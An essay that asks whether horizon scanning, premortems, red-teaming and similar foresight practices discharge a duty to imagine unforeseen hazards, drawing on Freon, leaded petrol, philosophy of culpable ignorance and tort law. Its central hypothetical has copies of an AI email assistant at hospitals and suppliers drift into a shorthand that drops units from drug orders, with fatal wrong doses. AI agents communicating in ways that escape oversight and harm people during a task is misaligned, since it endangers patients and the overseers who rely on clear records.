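# Whether horizon scanning and red-teaming satisfy a duty to imagine risks

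## The duty to imagine risks and the practices meant to meet it

People who build hazardous technology owe it to others to assess the dangers they know about and act on what they find. Some philosophers and public agencies add an earlier duty, the duty to imagine risks, which requires a reasonable effort to conceive of hazards that nobody has yet identified. Organisations that take this duty seriously usually turn to organised foresight, which includes practices such as horizon scanning, premortems, scenario exercises, red-teaming and open calls for risk hypotheses. An AI developer could do all of these and still release a system that causes a kind of harm nobody had thought of, and it's not obvious whether the developer would then deserve blame.

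Chlorofluorocarbons, which DuPont sold as Freon, show why the question is hard. Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases that poisoned people or caught fire, and a leak of one, methyl chloride, killed 15 people in Chicago in July 1929. In 1928, Charles Kettering of General Motors had asked his engineer Thomas Midgley for a replacement. According to Johnson (2023), in *The Brilliant Inventor Who Made Two of History’s Biggest Mistakes*, Midgley's team thought within hours of combining carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and in tests the compound was stable, did not burn and did not harm people or animals. EBSCO's *Midgley Introduces Dichlorodifluoromethane as a Refrigerant Gas* dates the compound's introduction to April 1930. That year Midgley inhaled the gas on stage at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and blew out a candle with it. Output rose from 545 tons in 1931 to 20,000 tons a year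 by 1945, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *CFCs Are Invented*.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the mechanism of the harm in 1974. Chlorofluorocarbons are so inert that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. They last for decades and drift upwards until, at 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light breaks the molecule and frees a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

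Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is still intact after the reaction and reacts with another ozone molecule, so a little chlorine can destroy a lot of the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

Even the best possible search for hazards, had General Motors commissioned one in 1930, would almost certainly have missed the exact mechanism by which the refrigerant gas damaged the ozone layer. Scientists already suspected that ozone blocked part of the sun's radiation, and the meteorologist G. M. B. Dobson had begun the first large-scale measurements of the ozone layer in 1926. But no human had visited the upper atmosphere before a balloon flight in 1931, and the instrument that would detect traces of the gas in ordinary air did not exist until the late 1950s. Johnson writes that nobody at the time even considered a link between the coils of a fridge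 and the stratosphere.

Midgley's team could perhaps have imagined a vaguer hazard. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 review of a century of hazards, classes the ozone damage before 1974 as a case of "ignorance", where both the impacts and their probabilities are unknown. For such cases it recommends using certain properties of a chemical, such as persistence, as predictors of harm before anyone knows what the harm is. The team knew that their gas was very stable, since stability was much of its appeal, and somebody could have asked where it would end up after leaking from refrigerators.

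That is easy to say now, because the Agency drew its lessons from cases like this one. Four decades later, the inertness of chlorofluorocarbons still misled a very good scientist. James Lovelock, who invented the detector and measured the compounds in the air, wrote in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard". The Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* explains that they seemed unchangeable and therefore safe. Rowland started from the same inertness and asked what eventually happens to a molecule that reacts with nothing. Rowland (1987) recalled taking his research proposal to the US Atomic Energy Commission that same year, and he had the mechanism within months. A search in 1930 might therefore have raised the worry that the gas would build up somewhere with unknown effects, but it could hardly have established what would happen. People would also have had to weigh that worry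 against the dangers of existing refrigerants, which were already killing people.

### Imagining, assessing, acting

The duty to imagine requires only a serious attempt to identify hazards. It is narrower than the duty to assess known risks, which includes weighing Freon against methyl chloride, and the duty to act, which includes limiting sales or paying somebody to monitor the air.

Assessment can't do this job by itself, and the Harvard researchers Roy and Zeckhauser use decision theory to explain why in *Ignorance*. In the standard theory, a decision maker assigns a value to each possible outcome, then scores each option by adding up the values weighted by their probabilities. Roy and Zeckhauser use "ignorance" for situations in which some of the outcomes cannot be identified. Leaving an outcome off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, so a correct calculation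 can still produce a badly wrong answer.

More familiar terms come from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, who separated known unknowns (things we know we do not know) from unknown unknowns (things we do not know we do not know). Philosophers also call unknown unknowns "deep ignorance". Hartford (2019), in *How Much Should a Person Know?*, describes a factory owner, Bob, who pours waste into his surroundings and never looks into how it affects the neighbours. Bob presumably knows he is leaving a question unanswered, whereas a shopper who has never heard of sweatshops does not realise that buying a cheap shirt raises one. Hartford argues that if deep ignorance always excused people, it would excuse those who never thought about their conduct, so there must also be a general duty to find out, as far as one is able, whether anything is at stake.

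Someone in deep ignorance doesn't know the stakes, so they can't use them to decide how far to look, as is often proposed. The maker of a new chemical or AI system is in a slightly better position than the shopper. It knows it is about to release something novel on a large scale, even when it can't name the harm, and that seems enough to give it some duty to look.

A company can fail over a hazard in three ways, and it matters which one happened. It may never conceive of the hazard, as with Freon in 1930. It may conceive of the hazard and dismiss it, as with leaded petrol, Midgley's other famous invention. The US surgeon general formed a committee on leaded petrol in 1925, and physicians and scholars argued against the industry at a public hearing. In January 1926 the committee reported that it had no conclusive evidence of risk to the general public. Finally, a company may notice signs of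 the hazard and carry on. Early in 1923 Midgley wrote that a year's work with organic lead had affected his lungs. He chose a golfing trip to Florida as his treatment, and the fuel went on sale that February. Within a few years eight workers at a single DuPont plant had died in delirium from lead poisoning and some 300 others had fallen ill.

More imagination would have done very little about leaded petrol, because doctors had already identified its dangers. Johnson therefore treats its risk to the public as a known unknown and the mistake as preventable, but treats Freon as an unknown unknown. The European Environment Agency's case studies include some harms that nobody could have foreseen and others where people clearly ignored warnings, some of them "loud and late".

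Which of these failures occurred can depend on how the hazard is described. A chemist who had said in 1930 that the gas might build up in the air would have imagined the danger if it is described broadly, but not if it is described precisely. Lovelock noticed the gas in the air, which looks like a warning sign today, but he had no harm in mind that it could indicate. Anyone who accuses or defends a developer after an accident will be tempted to pick the description that suits their side.

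### Five ways of looking

**Horizon scanning** is a systematic search of many sources for early signs of new threats and opportunities. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, describe the procedure behind an annual scan in conservation science. About 25 experts spend several months searching papers, reports, websites and conferences, and each submits short summaries of two to five issues. A facilitator circulates the summaries without names, and everyone scores each issue on a combination of novelty, plausibility and potential impact. The highest-scoring issues, about twice the number on the final list, go back to the group. Each participant investigates about five issues submitted by others, usually outside their own field. The group then meets, debates each issue and scores them again, and the top 15 are published.

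The rounds of anonymous scoring, which spare people from openly contradicting a senior colleague, come from the Delphi method, an older technique for pooling expert opinion. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* explains that the method lets people give their judgements privately and revise them after hearing other people's information and reasons.

The scoring method also affects which kinds of hazard are selected. For *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, at least 369 people contributed ideas and 20 core participants scored the resulting 81 issues from 1 to 1000. They gave low scores to issues that were well known, or that were obscure but unlikely to matter much. The organisers turned the scores into ranks and averaged them. Averaging puts a danger at a disadvantage if one participant sees it clearly and the other nineteen find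 it far-fetched. The ozone hypothesis would have been roughly such a case in 1930. Broad issues also tend to outscore specific ones, because a heading like "regulation of bioengineering" covers many narrower concerns.

Only some scanning looks for unlisted hazards. Wintle and colleagues separate exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signals of something new, from issue-centred scanning, which follows issues already identified to see whether they are emerging. Only the exploratory kind has much to do with the duty to imagine. Carney (2018), a practitioner in the British defence ministry's research laboratory, draws a similar line in *The Ten Commandments of Horizon Scanning*, arguing that people who look for what they already know or want are searching, not scanning. People often blur the difference. According to *Trouble on the horizon*, many studies of invasive species use "horizon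 scanning" to mean near-term information gathering about particular species. Software can blur it too, since an automated search needs keywords, and *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* credits human experts with spotting issues that have no keywords yet.

In principle, an exploratory scan can find a hazard that has already left a trace, such as an odd measurement or an early paper in another discipline. In 1930 the trace was Dobson's work on ozone, and the scan would have needed someone who knew that work and also thought about refrigerators. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* includes the general caveat that the issues on such a list represent the people who took part.

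In a **premortem**, the leader of a team about to carry out a plan announces, as if it were a fact, that the plan has already failed. Each member independently writes down reasons for the failure, the team reads them out in turn, and the planners change the plan to address the most serious ones. The exercise needs no outside sources, and it lets people voice doubts that would otherwise sound disloyal. It can bring out anything a member half knows, but it adds no new information. Midgley's team would probably have listed fires, leaks and poisonings, because those were the ways refrigerants had failed until then.

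In a **scenario exercise**, participants act out a possible crisis. Organisers write an opening situation and assign roles. The players make decisions, the organisers or an opposing team respond with new events, and everyone reviews the result. This can expose hazards that arise from how people and institutions react to each other, such as two teams each assuming the other will shut a system down. Most surprises have to come from the opposing team's free play, since the organisers have already imagined the opening crisis.

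**Red-teaming** means assigning people or software to attack or provoke a system to find out how it fails. The testers get access and a target, and they report what breaks to the builders. Red-teaming that tests for a list of known failures is a form of assessment. Open-ended red-teaming, in which the testers look for new kinds of failure, falls under the duty to imagine. Its great advantage is that the system's behavior can show its makers they were wrong, but it can reveal only what the system does in front of the testers. A red team in 1930 could have breathed Freon, heated it and run it through compressors for months without learning anything about its effect on the ozone layer.

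An **open call** invites the public, including people the organiser would not have known to ask, to submit hazards or failures that the organiser has not thought of. The organiser often offers a prize, and then sorts the submissions. Scanners sometimes use open calls to gather raw material, and Wintle and colleagues cite one on the future of the illegal wildlife trade. They also describe a related exercise in which Antarctic researchers submitted about 1,000 scientific questions online and 75 representatives cut these down to 80. An open call could in principle find any hazard that anyone has thought of, but someone still has to recognise it among the other submissions.

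### Steps or results

Whether these practices satisfy the duty depends on whether it is a procedural duty, which requires certain steps such as asking, searching and consulting, or a duty of result, which requires getting the answer right. The philosopher Gideon Rosen, whom Hartford quotes, describes a procedural duty when he says that we are obliged "to look around, to reflect, to seek advice".

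If the duty to imagine were a duty of result, General Motors and DuPont would have breached it in 1930 no matter how hard they searched, and so would every developer whose product did unforeseen harm. No practice could discharge the duty in advance, because a developer can never prove that its search found everything. Such a duty looks too harsh if some harms were unforeseeable. But a purely procedural duty is too easy to meet, because a company could satisfy it by holding a workshop and filing the minutes, even if the workshop had no chance of finding anything.

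A duty of reasonable effort is procedural, but the procedure must have some prospect of turning up the hazard, given what people know about how well such procedures work. A developer who diligently applies a useless method has not made a reasonable effort. Outsiders also need some way to tell a good search from a poor one, which is hard for horizon scans. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, a 2026 paper from the medical field, points out that there is no standard guidance for reporting how scanners identified, selected and prioritised their issues.

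The question therefore needs several kinds of evidence. Philosophical argument can address whether a careful search excuses the ignorance that remains, but it can't establish whether premortems find hazards. Statutes and court decisions show what the law has required of people who searched for risks and missed them. They don't settle the moral question, since a court can make a company pay for harm without considering the company blameworthy.

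Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a technique because one group uses it and another does not. But the experimenter must either score the answers against a list of known hazards or count ideas without knowing which are right. Studies of track records avoid this problem by comparing old lists of risks with later events. However, they usually lack a comparison group, and a warning that people heeded can look like a false alarm years later.

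Audits of AI developers' published policies and test reports show what the companies commit to and disclose, which may be more or less than what they do. After an incident, investigators with access to the developer's files may be able to say whether it never conceived of the hazard, dismissed it or ignored the signs. But a single incident cannot show how often careful developers miss hazards, and anyone judging it is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event more foreseeable after learning that it happened.

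## Whether a careful search excuses what it misses

Imagine that three AI developers, A, B and C, each release the same product, an assistant that reads and answers business email. Hospitals use it to order drugs, and suppliers use it to take the orders. Over several months, the hospitals' copies and the suppliers' copies shorten their messages to each other until some orders no longer state the unit of measurement. Patients receive the wrong doses, and some die. Nobody had described this hazard before the release.

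Developer A had not looked for hazards. Developer B had tested the assistant thoroughly, but only against a published list of known hazards such as fraud, leaks of private data and help with weapons. Developer C had worked through the same list and then spent months looking for hazards that weren't on it. It scanned research in other fields, ran premortems, asked the public for ideas, and paid outsiders to attack the system however they liked. Its staff wanted to find problems and took the results seriously. However, its testers always worked with one copy of the assistant at a time, and each test lasted days rather than months.

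Most people would blame A more than C. It is less obvious whether C deserves any blame, or whether B did much better than A. The answers depend on what makes ignorance blameworthy, and philosophers disagree about that.

### The case for excusing C

*Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999) describes Ed, who strays onto private land while walking in the woods. He looked out for signs but somehow missed them. He could have gone to the municipal office beforehand and checked every property line on his route, but only a person of "maximal prudence" would do that. Morality, like negligence law, requires only ordinary prudence. Rosen thinks Ed is blameless because he did what walkers normally owe to landowners.

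This verdict rests on a more general argument. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, introduces it with the example of Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, believing it is sugar. Anne seems to deserve blame for poisoning Bill only if she deserves blame for her mistake. Rosen, whose work Harman discusses, denies that the blame can start with the mistaken belief, because people do not choose their beliefs. A belief, he writes, "simply happens in me or to me". On his view, the blame has to start with something Anne did or failed to do earlier, such as neglecting to read a label.

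People therefore have only procedural duties to inform themselves, and no duty to end up knowing any particular thing. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the example of a driver backing up to park, who should make sure that nobody is standing behind the car. On Rosen's view, a driver who looks properly and still fails to see someone has done her duty. Likewise, C is blameless if it took every step it owed.

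C's staff may still have reason to feel bad about what happened. Rosen borrows the term "agent regret" from the philosopher Bernard Williams to describe what a careful driver feels after injuring a pedestrian through no fault of her own. The driver feels terrible because she caused the injury, but nobody should hold it against her. Rosen thinks the pedestrian has a moral obligation to forgive her, though that would be a lot to ask of the patients' families.

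An example with two doctors shows more clearly why the steps matter. Each prescribes a drug to which her patient turns out to be allergic. Neither patient knows about the allergy, and neither patient's records mention it. The careful doctor asks her patient and reads the records, while the careless doctor does neither. The careless doctor is at fault because she did not check, as the careful doctor did. Her fault can't be that she should have known about the allergy, since she would not have known even if she had done everything right.

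If no reasonable search would have found the problem with the units, A is in the careless doctor's position. It deserves blame for not looking, but it's unclear whether it also deserves blame for being ignorant of this hazard, and so for the deaths. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, counts people as culpably ignorant only if their ignorance resulted from something they did or failed to do. By that standard, A was not culpably ignorant of the hazard. It was still reckless, and Guerrero thinks people can deserve blame for recklessness even when it does no harm. A could cite C's failure as evidence that searching would have been pointless. Every firm that never looks could say the same, and nobody could check the claim properly because the search never took place. That is a practical reason to judge developers mainly by the steps they took.

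Rosen's view excuses more than C needs it to. He thinks people deserve blame for skipping a step only if they knew they should take it, or if their ignorance results from an earlier choice that they knew was wrong. In an example that Harman reports, a surgeon forgets to double-check a chart and orders the wrong type of blood. Rosen thinks she is blameless if she had no particular reason to expect that she would forget. A would then have an excuse too, provided it had never occurred to anyone there to look for hazards.

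Harman replies that only a false belief could excuse people, not mere ignorance. A doctor who forgets to check a chart still knows that she ought to check it, so she has no false belief that checking is unnecessary. Similarly, A's staff may never have considered whether it was acceptable to release an untested product. If so, they can't point to a false belief that made the release seem permissible.

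This objection does not defeat C's defence, which depends only on the claim that the duties are procedural. B's case depends on what ordinary prudence includes. If careful developers normally look beyond the list, B skipped a step. But if almost every developer stops at the list, B can say it did what developers normally do, and a whole industry could excuse itself by being equally lax.

### Searching without wanting to find

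In Hartford's second version of the story about Bob, the factory owner, Bob investigates his waste. He finds a near consensus that it is toxic and, in the quantities he releases, devastating. He also finds a few inconsistent results and some indication that small amounts are harmless. Bob dwells on the inconsistencies, decides that there will most likely be no harm, and carries on as before. Hartford stipulates that Bob reaches this belief because it saves him money. Bob has investigated and believes his conclusion, yet it would be odd to call him blameless.

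Quality-of-will accounts explain why. On these accounts, people deserve blame for their ignorance when it shows ill will or too little regard for others, and indifference is enough. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) uses the name "attributionism" for the view that a lack of moral concern makes ignorance culpable. On the rival view, volitionism, which is closer to Rosen's, people are culpable only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. An inquiry usually shows concern, but Bob had one done without caring much about the answer.

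Rosen's defenders can answer that reading the results fairly is one of the steps. Guerrero's reconstruction of Rosen's conditions for blameless ignorance includes a ban on intentional mistakes in reasoning. That covers Bob if he has some idea of what he is doing, but it's harder to cover a person whose interests steer him without his noticing. Harman, drawing on the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, describes people who benefit from a false belief and avoid information that would expose it, perhaps without realising it. Rosen would have to excuse them, but attributionists would not. A company's staff could easily end up in this state, sincerely regarding the odd results as noise, so Rosen's account seems to leave out something important.

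Attributionists have their own problem, because a company has no single will to examine. Outsiders would have to look at how it organised the search. They could ask whether the people in charge had the power to delay the release, whether their pay depended on the launch date, and what happened to results that didn't fit.

By this standard A does badly, because it ignored possible dangers to hospital patients. The judgment of B depends more on why it stuck to the list than on its tests. It made a mistake if it honestly thought the list was complete, but it resembles Bob if it stuck to the list because it expected to pass. C's sincerity counts strongly in its favour, although real concern for the patients would include some concern about whether the method works.

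### Effort and unknown stakes

Guerrero thinks the effort people owe to finding out the facts depends on what they are about to do, because "our epistemic obligations grow as the relevant context becomes more morally serious". Jack and Jill both want to know whether anyone is inside an abandoned house. Jack is counting the town's inhabitants, so he can knock, put his head round the door and shout. Jill is going to demolish the house, so she should check every room, perhaps twice.

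C may have done too little by this principle. Months of searching seem ample for an email assistant, but perhaps not for a system that hospitals use to order drugs. Unlike Jill, however, C was in deep ignorance, so it had no particular danger in mind that it could use to judge how hard to look.

Guerrero has a partial answer, since he thinks the duty also binds people who have never considered the stakes. He uses the word "blocker" for any state of affairs that would make an action wrong, such as somebody being in the house. In his view, people should ask before doing something serious whether there are any blockers, or at least any obvious ones. Jill's conduct would be worse if the question had never crossed her mind, and it never crossed A's. B did check for the obvious blockers, assuming the list was compiled reasonably well.

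Guerrero also limits the duty. In his example, Clint can turn on his kitchen light with either of two switches. The eastern switch also causes two people in New York City to have heart attacks, by some completely obscure route. Guerrero thinks it is reasonable for Clint never to have wondered whether he may use that switch.

A closer match for C is a president who must decide whether to sign a bill. She consults economists, lawyers, natural scientists, philosophers and others, deliberates for as long as she can, and signs. The law does more harm than a veto would have, for complicated reasons the experts could not have anticipated. Guerrero thinks that it would be unreasonable to expect more of her, and that she is therefore blameless even though the stakes were high.

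The size of the search C owed has to depend on the stakes someone could have recognised beforehand. Critics who know about the deaths can't show that C owed a larger search just by pointing out that lives were at stake, because lives were also at stake at Clint's light switch. C could recognise, among other things, how many hospitals would use the assistant and that they would order drugs with it. That was enough to require a serious search, but not enough to determine how long it should last.

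### What others could expect of the developer

In *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, FitzPatrick (2008) instead judges ignorance by what others could reasonably have expected the person to do to avoid or correct it. That depends on the person's abilities and opportunities, as in theories that tie negligence to a person's capacities. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sincerely believes that his business methods are acceptable. Potter has never knowingly neglected to examine his views, but he is arrogant and self-indulgent, and he dismisses his critics as naive. FitzPatrick thinks he still deserves blame, because he had the chance to know better and passed it up by indulging those vices.

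Potter can't claim that he didn't know how to test a belief. He would not study the stock market by relying on one group of analysts with a vested interest in the answer, and he could have held his moral beliefs to the same standard. A similar argument applies to B. Software companies know from their security work that checking for known bugs does not find new ones, and many pay outsiders to hunt for flaws that nobody has listed. If B did this for security, it could hardly claim that it had never thought to look for hazards beyond a list.

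The test also makes the developer's position important. Hartford cites Steve Vanderheiden's view that states and other large organisations can process much more information than individuals, so their ignorance is harder to excuse. Even Rosen allows that an expert whom others have trusted with a high-stakes decision may be at fault for not knowing something that was extremely difficult to know. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody has a duty to know anything. Perhaps he means that experts have a duty to take much more demanding steps. In that case C must show that its search was good by expert standards, not just that its staff did their best.

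Organisations also have less excuse for overlooking information they already hold. In a variation on the trespassing case, somebody has put a detailed map of the property lines in Ed's backpack without telling him. Ed could learn the boundaries by opening the bag, but Rosen thinks he is still blameless because he has no reason to believe the map is there. Suppose an engineer at C had seen an order without units during a trial and had filed a report that nobody read. C could not use Ed's excuse, because its duties include making sure that such reports reach someone who can act on them.

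Judging developers by what they could have foreseen can conflict with the idea that blameless ignorance excuses people. Suppose B did not realise that its narrow search would leave it ignorant of serious hazards, and was not to blame for failing to realise this. If blameless ignorance excuses people, it should excuse B, even if a reasonable developer would have foreseen the problem. Miller, in *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, argues that philosophers who trace blame back to an earlier choice face this tension and would do better to require actual foresight. FitzPatrick can avoid it because, on his view, B is to blame for the narrow search itself, as long as B chose it out of something like complacency.

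A has no defence under FitzPatrick's test unless something prevented it from looking. C shows none of the vices he mentions. Whether it did enough depends on whether others could reasonably have expected it to run several copies of the assistant together for months. C would have to justify not doing so if developers had cheap and familiar ways to do it, but probably not if the necessary tools did not exist. FitzPatrick concedes that thoughtful people can get difficult facts wrong without being to blame, and that we "lack any clear or general criteria" for separating these cases from those where people ought to know better.

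### Too demanding or too weak

Hartford doubts that anyone can draw such a line for ordinary people. Her example is Samuel, who buys vegetables without knowing that horribly exploited labourers harvested them. If he could have found this out online in a few minutes, it seems fair to blame him. But countless other facts that bear on what he buys, what he says to people and how he votes are just as easy to look up, and nobody has time to look into them all. Any duty to investigate that Samuel could live with would therefore also excuse his ignorance about the vegetables.

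Hartford considers and rejects several ways out, including the view that people need only keep up with common knowledge, meaning issues that have already attracted wide attention. B's published list has much the same role for a developer. She objects that the issues people attend to may be very different from the ones they ought to attend to. News coverage favours the sensational over slow and constant suffering, and a list of AI hazards could be lopsided for similar reasons.

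Another option is to excuse people for whatever they missed if they have informed themselves well enough overall. Hartford points out that Samuel's ignorance about the vegetables seems no better if he knows a great deal about endangered leopard toads. C would therefore be unwise to defend itself by saying that it found forty other hazards. It would do better to argue that its methods could have turned up the missing units, whereas Samuel's reading about toads could never have told him anything about vegetables. But this argument is vulnerable too, because C's testers used only one copy at a time and so had little chance of finding a problem that arises between copies.

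A developer's situation differs somewhat from Samuel's. It has only one product to investigate, can hire people to help, and can hold the product back. More importantly, Samuel seems blameworthy because the facts were easy to look up, but nobody could have looked up a hazard that nobody had described. The complaint that a modest duty is too weak in the single case therefore has less force here, although it would apply again if C could easily have found the hazard in a paper.

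A version of the dilemma remains even for new hazards. After the accident, a critic can say that running two copies together would have cost only $50,000. But if 200 other tests looked equally promising beforehand, running them all would have cost about $10 million, and someone could always propose another. Telling developers to search to a reasonable degree doesn't help. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same complaint about duties to reflect, which it says are too vague to be useful when they ask only for a reasonable amount of reflection. C needs some way of deciding when to stop.

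### When to stop looking

Decision theory provides a rule. A developer should keep searching as long as

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the next stretch of searching finds a serious hazard, L is the loss that the find would avert, and c is the cost of that stretch, including what users lose by waiting.

Suppose that each week of searching costs C $200,000 and that finding a hazard would avert $50 million of harm. C has a 2 per cent chance of finding one in the first week, and the chance halves each week as the easier hazards run out.

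| Week | Chance of a find | Expected loss averted | Cost of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | 1% | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 | 0.5% | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| 4 | 0.25% | $125,000 | $200,000 |

C should stop after the third week. If a find would instead avert $5 billion of harm, then by the same calculation C should stop after the ninth. A hundredfold error in estimating the loss changes the length of the search only threefold, which is encouraging.

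However, that result assumes that the chance halves every week. If it stays at 1 in 1,000 and $50 million is at stake, each week of searching averts an expected loss of $50,000, and C should never start. With $5 billion at stake, each week averts an expected loss of $5 million, and C should continue until it finds something. The rule is still useful against A, because on most plausible numbers the first week of searching is well worth the money.

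For hazards that nobody has conceived, C has no sound basis for either p or L. A developer that calculates them from a list of known hazards in effect gives every unlisted hazard a probability of zero, the mistake Roy and Zeckhauser describe. Applying the rule then leads to roughly what B did.

C could add an entry for "something else" and estimate its probability from the search so far, using a method devised by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the share of observations so far that are the only one of their kind. If C's testers have reported 400 failures, and 12 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 3 per cent (12 divided by 400).

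When that figure nears zero, more testing of the same sort is unlikely to reveal much. But the estimate covers only what that sort of testing can reach. C's figure could have fallen to zero while every hazard that involves two copies remained hidden. The estimate also doesn't help with L, since a new kind of failure might be trivial or kill people.

Another objection to the rule, a moral one, is that it sets the developer's costs against the patients' losses as if the same people bore both. Philosophers who think of morality as a set of duties may want a different account of when to gather more information. People often know too little about their options to apply a moral theory, and a common remedy is to make their duties depend on what they believe about their situation. Holly Smith argues in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* (2014) that duty-based theories of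 this kind cannot correctly determine when a person ought to find out more before acting.

Two replies try to defend these theories. Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, develops principles for how much moral weight particular actions should have in such theories. Lee-Stronach (2020), in *The Problem of Ignorance*, argues that their proponents can use decision theory to measure the moral importance of information. Neither reply seems to help much with deep ignorance. If duties depend on beliefs, there is very little to weigh when C has no belief about the missing units.

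C could still have believed that its search was incomplete. Smith observes that people often can and should put off a decision until they have better information, and C could have delayed the release or started with a few hospitals. Whether C would be to blame for going ahead despite gaps it knew about is a separate question.

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, thinks a mere possibility of harm deserves more attention when it isn't balanced by an equally plausible harm from the alternative. An email assistant might start a war by some route that nobody can trace, but withholding the assistant might start one too. If there is no reason to favour one story over the other, neither should affect the decision. Hansson also gives more weight to a possibility when the technology is new, when its effects have no clear limits in space and time, and when it interferes with a complex system. Chlorofluorocarbons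 would have caused concern on all of these grounds.

A developer can use considerations like these to decide where to look for risks, but not when to stop looking. C's assistant was new, could spread to thousands of firms, and would change how hospitals and suppliers dealt with each other. C therefore had a reason to run several copies together for a while, even with no particular accident in mind. Whether C deserves blame for not doing so depends on what the test would have cost, and on whether developers at the time had reason to think they would learn anything from it that they hadn't learned from tests on a single copy.

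## How the law treats a developer who looked and did not see

If the families of the patients who received the wrong doses sued A, B and C, the outcome would depend heavily on which court heard the case. C's months of searching would be its main defence under some rules and irrelevant under others.

Judges and legislators consider blame, but also who can afford to pay and how a rule will affect an industry. Still, they have had to decide real cases about people who took care and missed something anyway, so their decisions are useful evidence of how institutions treat the problem.

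### Reasonable care

In common-law countries the usual claim would be negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, which a company owes to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. The families would have to show that the harm was foreseeable, that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the deaths.

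The American judge Learned Hand turned the first part into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. This is in effect the rule for when to stop searching, and it is just as hard to apply to a hazard that nobody has conceived. Courts rarely do this calculation. They mostly consider what a reasonable person would have done with the knowledge available at the time.

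*Roe v Minister of Health*, an English case from 1954, shows that liability can depend on when a danger became known. Two men went into a Chesterfield hospital in 1947 for minor operations and came out paralysed. The hospital had stored its glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the court accepted that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The medical literature did not warn of this danger until 1951. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, and Lord Justice Denning said the court must not look at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". C's lawyers would certainly cite him, though jurors who know about the deaths may find his advice hard to follow.

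American courts have expected manufacturers to do more than know what their profession already knows, which is all that *Roe* might suggest a developer must do. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker who had become fatally ill from asbestos. It held the manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, who keeps up with research and tests the product, and said that the amount of research should match the danger. That is very close to Guerrero's view that people owe more inquiry when more is at stake. However, doctors had been writing about asbestos for decades, and the manufacturers had failed to test or warn. The case therefore offers little support for a duty to imagine hazards that no expert has described.

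A could still escape liability on causation. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), three night watchmen came to a casualty department vomiting after drinking tea, and the doctor on duty sent them away without seeing them. One died of arsenic poisoning. The judge found that the doctor had been negligent but that the man would have died even with proper treatment, so his widow lost. Likewise, even though A was at fault for not looking, it would not have to pay for the deaths if no reasonable search would have found the problem with the units.

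The foreseeability requirement again raises the problem of how broadly to describe a hazard. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), a ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. The trial judge had found that nobody could have foreseen oil burning on water, and the Privy Council held that the ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire. Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a boy had knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and been badly burned in the explosion that followed. The House of Lords ruled in his favour because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

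C would argue that nobody could foresee two copies of an assistant inventing a shorthand. The families would argue that anyone who sells ordering software to hospitals can foresee a garbled order leading to a wrong dose. *Hughes* supports the families, since the general kind of harm was foreseeable even if the way it happened was strange. C would then have to rely on the quality of its search. But the result is hard to predict. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" and point out that courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair.

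### When the whole industry stops at the list

B's best argument was that it did what developers normally do. Judge Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a storm sank the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one company on the coast routinely supplied radios to its tugs, so the tugs' owners could say they had followed the custom of the trade.

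Hand ruled against the tug owners. He agreed that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but held that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must decide in the end what care requires.

Custom still matters as evidence, and it counts more strongly against defendants than for them. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, while following the applicable regulations is normally necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. If most developers did open-ended red-teaming, B's failure to do it would be strong evidence of negligence. If almost none did, B could still lose, but the families would have more to prove.

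A plaintiff who argues that the developer should have searched further would mainly have to prove that the extra search was worth doing. The radio in *T.J. Hooper* was cheap, and everyone knew that it could receive a weather forecast. Nobody can say with the same confidence that another month of open-ended testing will reveal a fatal hazard. The case removes the excuse that everyone else was equally lax, but it doesn't show that any particular method of looking for unlisted hazards is as cheap and as clearly useful as a radio was.

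### Negligence and AI models

Courts have hardly tested these rules on the companies that build general-purpose AI. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that American courts have begun to hear the first major batch of injury suits about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents. Legislators have so far responded mostly to harms such as suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged.

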